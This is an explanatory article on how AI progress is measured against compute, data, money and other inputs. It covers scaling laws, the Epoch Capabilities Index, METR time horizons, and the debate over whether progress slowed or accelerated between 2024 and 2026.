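# Measuring AI progress per unit of compute, data, energy, money and research effort, and whether it is slowing or accelerating

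## Capability, inputs and the ways of relating them

Input-adjusted measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) compare how capable AI systems have become with the computation, data, energy, money and research effort used to develop them. All of these inputs have grown while the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, has advanced. Whether AI progress is slowing or accelerating therefore depends on which gain one divides by which input and on what one holds fixed, and different choices can give opposite answers.

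### How developers make and run a model

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, programs that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers make such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a neural network a large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions improve. The result is a base model. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this stage as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits.

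Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, a rival developer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn during RL to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that, roughly, pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness, the software around the model, lets the model apply it.

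Running the finished model, called inference, also takes computation. The amount rises with the size of the model and the length of the answer. It rises steeply for reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and generate long intermediate reasoning before answering. Developers can also shift computation between training and inference. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) explains that training a small model on more text than is ideal for a given amount of training computation makes its predictions somewhat worse than that computation could have achieved, but reduces the computation needed for each answer.

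### The inputs, and which contain others

Six inputs recur in the literature:

- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training a model takes;
- inference compute, the operations that running it takes, including any reasoning before the answer;
- data, usually counted in tokens;
- energy, the electricity that the chips and their cooling consume;
- money;
- research effort, meaning researchers' working time and the computation they use up on experiments.

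These inputs overlap, so they cannot be added together. Training compute already accounts for the amount of data. A standard approximation, which *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* uses, puts compute at 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Energy is compute divided by the efficiency of the hardware, so a chip that performs twice as many operations per joule needs half the electricity for the same compute.

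Money is the broadest of the six, since it buys or rents the chips and pays for electricity, salaries and datasets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, including RL practice environments. A model of a given quality may therefore become cheaper because chips or power cost less or because methods improved, and the price alone does not separate these causes. Research effort differs somewhat from the rest because most of it goes into finding better methods and data that many later models share. A figure for one model's training compute normally leaves out the experiments that came before the final run.

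### The scaling law

In pretraining, results follow compute with unusual regularity. Researchers call the pattern a scaling law, and its simplest form is

loss = floor + A × compute^(−α)

Loss is the model's average error in predicting text. Researchers find A, α and the floor by fitting the curve to a series of training runs. The floor is the error that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, several words could follow "I really like". Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret the floor as the entropy of the data, its built-in randomness. They call the rest the reducible loss and interpret it as the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the law as a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, which is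 true only of the reducible loss once the formula includes a floor.

A straight line on such axes means that equal proportional gains need equal multiplications of the input. The fit that DeepMind researchers published with their 2022 model Chinchilla makes a convenient example. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* restates it as a function of compute alone, with a floor of 1.69 and two power-law terms whose exponents (0.156 and 0.151) are close enough to act as one. It gives these values:

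| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.34 | 0.65 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| 10^23 | 2.01 | 0.32 |
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10^25 | 1.85 | 0.16 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute reductions shrink, from about 0.2 for the first increase to a third of that for the last. Halving the reducible loss requires 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which here is about 90 times.

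That factor is very sensitive to α. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which made these laws famous, used no floor and found an exponent of about 0.054. Taken literally, that would mean halving the loss takes nearly 400,000 times as much compute. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the discrepancy to the missing floor, which biased the early exponents. The exponent also depends on the kind of data. For images of 8 by 8 pixels, Henighan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.19, so a 38-fold increase in compute would be enough.

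Loss is only a stand-in for what people want from a model, so returns need not dwindle to nothing as loss nears its floor. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images, then retrained them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had begun to level off. A small fall in loss can bring a large gain in useful ability, and the formula doesn't show how large the gain will be.

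### Three scales for the output

Pretraining loss is the first of three output scales in common use. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to each actual next token in a text it was not trained on. For example, if the text continues "I really like" with "chocolate" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the token contributes 1.61 to the average. This average is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 1.61 corresponds to a perplexity of 5, which is the uncertainty of an even choice among five tokens.

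A model's loss means little unless the reader knows what text it was measured on. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's published record covers 13 base models, all measured on one fixed set of code from the company's own codebase, which the company held out of training. Another developer's figures would not be comparable, because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

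Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and credits much of the difference to RL. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) looked for the same effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among those with equal base perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast over time as they did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

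Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do measure the finished product. Their weakness is that each one covers a narrow band of difficulty, so that early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the item response theory that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different tests:

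score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the predicted score is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty and 88% for a model two units above. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

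The formula fixes neither a zero nor a unit, because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves every predicted benchmark score unchanged. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) indicates that Epoch AI sets both by convention, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. On Epoch AI's published list, GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026, scores about 159. Because the zero is a convention, differences between ECI scores are informative but ratios of scores are not, so GPT-5 is not "15% more capable" than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

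A single number per model is also a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images.

The third scale, the time horizon, measures capability in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of the human time and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. That is how long the tasks take a person. The model may finish much sooner, and it fails half of the tasks of that length.

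The human times are estimates. METR averages the times of successful attempts on each task, and it had to guess the times for tasks that no person completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

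Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that at the top of the range, capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure.

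The two benchmark-based scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon across the models they compared. In their fit, equal increases in the score multiply the horizon by equal factors, and the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies it by about 48. Analysts therefore usually plot the horizon on a logarithmic axis and the ECI on a linear one.

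### Three kinds of measure

After choosing an output scale and an input, one can relate them in three ways. With cars, for example, one can track the price of a car with a given size, speed and safety rating from year to year. One can also track how good a car $30,000 buys each year, or the price of the best car on sale.

For AI, a fixed-capability measure tracks the input needed to reach a set level of performance, such as the training compute needed to match GPT-4. A fixed-budget measure tracks the best performance achievable with a set amount of input, such as 10^24 FLOP. A frontier-cost measure tracks what developers spend to get the best performance available at the time. Any of the six inputs can replace price in these measures.

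The fixed-capability and fixed-budget measures record the same improvement in different ways. Epoch AI plots capability as a rising line against training compute. A better algorithm or better data shifts the line to the left, so a given capability needs less compute and a given compute budget yields more capability. The fixed-capability measure records the horizontal distance between the old and new lines, and the fixed-budget measure records the vertical distance. On the Chinchilla curve, a method that cut the compute needed for a given loss tenfold would lower the loss of a 10^23 FLOP run from 2.01 to 1.91, a drop of just under 5%. The frontier-cost measure also depends on how far along the line developers choose to go, so it can rise while the other two improve.

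The horizontal distance is called software efficiency. It measures how much less compute the same capability needs because of better algorithms or data. Many sources call its growth "algorithmic progress", a label that Epoch AI considers misleading because much of the gain may come from data. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP, because 2023 methods would have needed that much for the same result. A single multiplier is exact at every scale only if the old and new lines are parallel. If the new method gains more at larger scales, the multiplier depends on the size of the run.

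## How the choice of ratio and scale can reverse the answer

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that AI developers' progress was stalling. By March 2026 a widely read analyst was calling the improvement exponential, and Epoch AI had calculated that progress sped up in the same years as those reports. Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides divided different gains by different inputs and measured the gains on different scales.

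### The wall reports of 2024

Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* compares three of the reports. OpenAI employees had told The Information that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on its predecessor by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. This comparison measures progress per flagship release. *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), published by Reuters, reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, thought results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view concerns progress per unit of pretraining compute and data.

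Bloomberg's report, which NDTV ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, compared improvement with cost for Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic had trained but not released. According to a person familiar with the matter, the model did better on evaluations than the older version, but not by as much as its size and its cost to build and run warranted.

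The same period looks like a speed-up when progress is measured as gain per year rather than by any of the three ratios. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the reports with "There is no wall". The company had just released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Brown was measuring progress per unit of inference compute and Sutskever per unit of pretraining compute, so both could be right.

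The phrase "diminishing returns" added to the confusion, because under the scaling law each additional FLOP brings a smaller gain even when training goes to plan. There would be a wall in a stronger sense if a model performed worse than the scaling law predicts. The reports on Orion and 3.5 Opus hint at this, because they compare the models with what their developers expected, but they give no loss or score to check. Bloomberg's sources also blamed Orion's weak coding partly on a lack of code to train on. A shortage of data can hold a model back even if the returns to increasing compute and data together haven't changed.

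### The reception of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to two former employees cited in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025), the company had meant it to be GPT-5 but never saw the across-the-board jump that name would have implied. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current methods, called it "a nothing burger", again judging progress per release.

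GPT-4.5 looked even worse per dollar of use. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) lists its prices at $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which are 30 and 15 times GPT-4o's prices of $2.50 and $10. In OpenAI's own comparisons, it beat GPT-4o between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the type of query.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-4.5's improvement with the increase in training compute. In a post that Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price* reproduces, he explained that each increase of 0.5 in the GPT version number meant roughly ten times as much pretraining compute, so the release gave a rough measure of how much a tenfold increase improves the model. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. He had found the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 just as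 hard to demonstrate, so by this ratio the returns looked about the same as before, although people often cite the small gains in GPT-4.5 as evidence of a slowdown.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) presented it as the latest sign that progress on large language models had stalled. Newport, who wrote the article, summarised the reasoning in a post on a personal site, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. According to the post, developers kept enlarging their models after GPT-4 but gained less from it, and then turned to post-training, which raised scores on particular tests. This evidence concerns gains per unit of pretraining, which is narrower than the headline's question about AI as a whole. Marcus told Newport that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. That claim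 is about the gain in usefulness per year, for which Marcus offered no measurement.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objects that critics compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Release schedules had changed. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, while models that have led since February 2024 stayed first for a median of seven weeks. More frequent releases divide a year's gain among more models, so the gain per release can fall while the gain per year rises.

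Whether growth in AI time horizons has slowed depends on whether it is measured per model generation or per month. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's at 25 times GPT-4's, which is a slowdown per generation. However, GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came only 29 months after GPT-4. The horizon therefore doubled slightly faster over the second interval, every 6.2 months instead of every 6.6. Individual horizon estimates are too uncertain for that small difference to mean much, but the figures don't show a stall.

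The choice of test also matters. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPT-4 scored 86%. GPT-5 could not have repeated that 42-point rise, because only 14 points were left. On SWE-bench Verified, a harder test of real programming problems, Obsolete reports scores of 2.8% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 65% for GPT-5.

### One set of trends, several answers

A made-up example with constant growth rates shows how far the measures can diverge. Suppose a capability index equals 10 × log10(effective compute). Each year the training compute of the best model grows 4×, software efficiency grows 3×, and a dollar buys 1.3× as much computation. These rates are rounded but realistic. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites estimates of 4.5× a year for frontier compute and 3× for software efficiency. Its own guess for future compute growth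 is 3.5× a year, the product of growth in spending (2.6×) and in computation per dollar (1.35×).

Let the best model in year 0 use 10^25 FLOP and cost $100 million to train.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute (FLOP) | Index | Cost of the best model | Cost of reaching index 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 250.0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 260.8 | $308 million | $26 million |
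| 2 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 271.6 | $947 million | $6.6 million |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^28 | 282.4 | $2.9 billion | $1.7 million |

Effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12× a year, so the index gains 10 × log10(12), or 10.8, points each year. Reaching a fixed level takes a third as much compute each year, and the price per unit of compute falls by a factor of 1.3, so the cost of reaching that level falls by a factor of 3.9 a year. The best model uses four times as much compute each year, so its cost rises by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1. Index points per FLOP fall by a factor of 3.8 in the first year. One could truthfully describe this record as steady progress, rapidly falling costs, rapidly rising spending or sharply diminishing returns.

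Now suppose that compute growth drops to 2× a year and nothing else changes.

| Measure | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per year | 10.8 | 7.8 |
| Index points per tenfold increase in training compute | 18 | 26 |
| Index points per tenfold increase in training cost | 22 | 42 |
| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level | 3.9× | 3.9× |

Progress per year has slowed by more than a quarter, progress per tenfold increase in compute has risen by almost half, and the cost of a fixed level falls exactly as fast as before. With methods held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points in both columns, so the rise in the second row does not mean that compute has become more productive. The second row rises because better software adds another 4.8 points a year regardless of compute, and when compute grows more slowly, each tenfold increase takes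 longer and includes more of those software gains.

The example assumes that software efficiency keeps growing at 3× a year after compute growth slows. But researchers use compute for experiments, so slower compute growth might also slow the growth of software efficiency.

The same arithmetic explains how GPT-4.5 could disappoint even if the scaling law held. Ten times the compute with unchanged methods adds 10 points, but a frontier gaining 10.8 points a year would have risen about 21 in the nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI surely improved its methods too, so the real shortfall would be smaller. Still, a model whose main advance was size would look weak beside rivals that had also gained from new training methods.

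### Average and marginal returns

"Points per FLOP" can mean the average return or the marginal return. The average return is the index divided by the training run's total compute. The marginal return is the extra index points divided by the extra compute that went with them. In the first version of the example, the first year's 10.8 points came with an extra 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the second year's 10.8 points came with an extra 12 × 10^25, so the marginal return falls fourfold a year.

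The average return depends on where the scale's zero is set. Subtracting 249 from every index value changes the first two models' scores from 250 and 260.8 to 1 and 11.8. Compute still quadruples, but the average return now almost triples instead of falling by a factor of 3.8. The marginal return stays the same. Since the zero of the ECI is a convention, an average number of ECI points per FLOP has no meaning.

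Everyday statements about intelligence have a similar problem. Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, a response to the Bloomberg report, gives the example of a person who has absorbed ten well-chosen economics books and then reads 100 more, and argues that this person's knowledge probably would not even double. Most people would agree that the later books teach less than the earlier ones, but saying that knowledge "doubles" requires a zero point and a unit of knowledge, and nobody has defined either. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Platformer, made the same point about calling a model "3x smarter" than its predecessor.

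The marginal return matters most to a developer deciding what to do next. Axios' *GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reports that Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer at OpenAI, took o1's better results than GPT-4.5 on most problems as a sign that pretraining wasn't the best use of compute in 2025. He didn't consider pretraining dead, but thought reasoning first had "to catch up to log-linear returns", meaning that each multiplication of compute by the same factor brings the same gain.

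The argument works because a tenfold increase takes little compute when the starting amount is small. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 10^24 for reinforcement learning, and that a tenfold increase in either would bring the same gain. The increase in reinforcement learning takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the increase in pretraining takes a hundred times as much. The developer should expand reinforcement learning first, even though pretraining works as well as before. The advantage shrinks with each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and Redwood Research guesses that the amount used for o3 was already similar to the compute used to pretrain GPT-4.

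o1 outperformed GPT-4.5, which showed that pretraining was the worse investment at the time, but not whether returns to pretraining had fallen below their earlier trend. Redwood Research thought they might have, but noted that OpenAI had probably not applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 very effectively.

Customers also compare marginal returns, but their alternatives can include employing people. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that GPT-4.5 was about 20% better at extracting information from very large datasets. He expected banks and law firms to pay five or ten times as much for such a model on critical work, because employing people would cost even more.

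### Bending the vertical axis

In *The Shape of the Thing*, published in March 2026, Mollick called the improvement in AI exponential, citing METR's time horizons and four tests scored in percentages. Mollick measured progress only against calendar time. Splained's *Large language models are not improving exponentially* replied that a percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. On GDPval, where industry experts compare AI's work with that of professionals, Mollick's fitted curve doubled every 237 days and would have passed 100% within weeks. An S-shaped logistic curve fit the four tests better, and Splained took this as evidence that progress was slowing.

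Splained is right about the exponential curves, but the conclusion about slowing doesn't follow. In the formula behind the ECI, a model's score on a test is an S-shaped function of its capability, so steady progress produces slow, then fast, then slow gains on any single test. The next table takes the steady index from the example and adds scores on an invented test with a difficulty of 270 and a slope of 0.2.

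| Year | Index | Effective compute (year 0 = 1) | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.0 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 260.8 | 12 | 14% |
| 2 | 271.6 | 144 | 58% |
| 3 | 282.4 | 1,728 | 92% |
| 4 | 293.2 | 20,736 | 99% |

All three columns rank the five models in the same order, but progress is linear in the first, exponential in the second and S-shaped in the third. If the scores only rank the models, there is no reason to treat one column's shape as truer than the others, and anyone can produce an acceleration or a plateau by relabelling the axis. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* argues that a 10-point gain early on may represent quite different progress from one later, because the test's designers may have clustered the tasks around one level of difficulty.

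Splained's other objection, that the scores are not divided by cost, is harder to dismiss. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, one of Mollick's four tests, the top-scoring configuration of GPT-5.4 cost $8.08 per attempt, while a much weaker configuration of GPT-5.1 cost $0.28. Part of the gain over time may therefore come from heavier spending on each answer. Settling that question requires a comparison at equal cost, because relabelling the axis does not account for spending.

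### What relabelling leaves unchanged

A fixed-capability measure avoids the problem of the vertical axis altogether. Suppose researchers want the cheapest model that scores at least 250 on the index. If they rename every score by any rule that keeps the order, the threshold gets a new name too, and exactly the same models pass. The cheapest of them is still the same model at the same cost. In symbols, for any increasing function g,

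capability ≥ c exactly when g(capability) ≥ g(c)

The choice of scale therefore doesn't change the input needed to reach the level in any year, or the ratio between two years. In the example, the cost of reaching the first model's level falls 3.9× a year in every column of the last table. Dollars and FLOP have a real zero, so "3.9 times cheaper" can be taken literally.

The growth in the cost of the best model also stays the same when the vertical axis is relabelled, because a ranking is enough to identify the best model. The gain from a fixed budget can change, because its size is a distance on that axis. Points per year and points per tenfold increase in compute can change for the same reason.

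In practice, the result still depends a little on the scale. Researchers seldom find a model exactly at the chosen level in both years, so they estimate the cost from models just above and below it, and that estimate depends on how they space the scores. The effect is small when many models score close to the chosen level.

The choice of capability level matters more. A method that helps only in large training runs reduces the resources needed to reach high levels but not low ones. Redwood Research suspects that reducing the resources needed to reach an existing level is at first easier than advancing the frontier, but that such reductions run out sooner. Measured efficiency rates differ between levels. The measure cannot be applied to a level that no earlier model had reached, because there is no earlier figure to compare with.

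Changing the task can change which model ranks higher. In the results that Willison collected, GPT-4.5 gave false answers to 37% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, against 80% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. On a coding test, however, GPT-4.5 scored 45% and o3-mini 60%. A statement about the cost of "o3-mini's level" is therefore incomplete unless the task is specified. Redwood Research likewise notes very large gains in mathematics and competition programming that seem to carry over less well to other fields.

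### Whether capability has a scale of its own

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure works well as the vertical axis of a graph of AI capability. Claims that progress is exponential, or that one release was a bigger leap than another, require a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature. Getting from test scores to capability takes two inferences, first from the answers to the ability that the test measures, and then from that ability to what people care about. Either step may stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 in mathematics and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but the scores don't show that the first is 50% better.

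Lewis applies this to the ECI. The distances between models on the index come from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same kind of S-curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

The mix of tests has also changed. Lewis estimates that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Part of the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024 may therefore come from the change in tests. METR's tasks similarly combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, so its agreement with the ECI may not be independent confirmation. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

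Minutes are an odd scale for capability, even though time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The best reply is that people can often rank the gaps between things as well as the things themselves. Lewis accepts this, and gives the example that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. If nearly everyone agrees that progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 was larger than progress from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, then equal numbers of minutes can't represent equal amounts of progress. Each such judgement rules out some of the possible relabellings, and a complete and consistent ranking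 of gaps would leave only the zero and the unit to be chosen by convention. Nobody has a ranking that fine, so the reply supports coarse statements, such as that GPT-5 was a substantial advance on GPT-4, but not a figure like Epoch AI's 90% acceleration, which holds only on the scale of the ECI.

Comparing frontier models with those behind them can help show whether an apparent acceleration is real or comes from a distortion in the scale. If the scale is distorted at a particular level of capability, the trailing models should appear to speed up when they reach that level, rather than at the same time as the frontier models. The test is imperfect because new methods take time to spread to the developers behind, so a real acceleration could also appear later in their models.

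Another option is to express capability in units of input, as effective compute does. Effective compute has a zero and a unit, and it is based on fixed-capability ratios, so relabelling test scores doesn't affect it. But it leaves open how much a twelvefold gain is worth to anyone. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad way to judge that, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also recommends evidence such as usage and willingness to pay, while warning that it arrives later and is harder to collect. Test results and value can be only loosely related, even within one occupation. By Lewis's account, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five during 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of working programmers found effects ranging from a 20% loss of productivity to a heavily qualified 20% gain.

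## Progress per calendar year, before any adjustment

Capability gains per calendar year are the record that we must be able to explain with any input-adjusted measure. On most scales analysts have tested, the frontier has advanced at least twice as fast since reasoning models arrived in late 2024 as it did before. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in late 2025 and, if so, why.

### Testing for a change of pace

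In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four scales. It used the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, and built two more indices by much the same method as the ECI. One combines several mathematics benchmarks. The other uses WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each scale, with t standing for time in years:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
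|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Jumps and changes once |
| Bent line | A line with at most one bend | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
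| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured the prediction error over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first forecasts used data up to June 2024.

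Epoch AI ran the comparison on four versions of the data. In one, it drew straight lines between successive record-setting models and took a value for each day, so that a burst of releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence for a speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular shape. The shape matters a great deal for forecasting, because the reasoning split implies a constant pace from now on, while the hyperbola implies explosive growth. None of the eight curves levels off smoothly, so a slowdown could have shown up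 only as a flatter second line.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on such restrictive conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

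The exception matters because the other three scales rely heavily on programming and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. Such problems suit reinforcement learning, and developers have worked hard on them, so the speed-up may be smaller for work that is harder to check.

### The trends in 2026

Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models before and alongside them. The pace has barely changed during the reasoning era. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

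No model on the list beat Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 between June and mid-August. The trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August, but the 90% prediction interval for a new record-setting model ran from 161.2 to 169.9, so a two-month pause is well within the usual scatter.

METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. In METR's fits, the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (about 3.6-fold growth a year) and every 131 days from 2023 onward (about 6.9-fold a year).

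Forecasts based on the slower rate soon looked too cautious. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

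Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November 2026, adding tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

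AI performance on developers' own research work may lag further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures OpenAI and Google had released about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would be little evidence about the pace of progress, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

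### The sigmoid hypothesis

A doubling time assumes exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data supported a coming plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to the horizons in minutes of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Growth along a sigmoid slows after its inflection point, which their fit put at 6 June 2025.

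METR rejects S-curve fits because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

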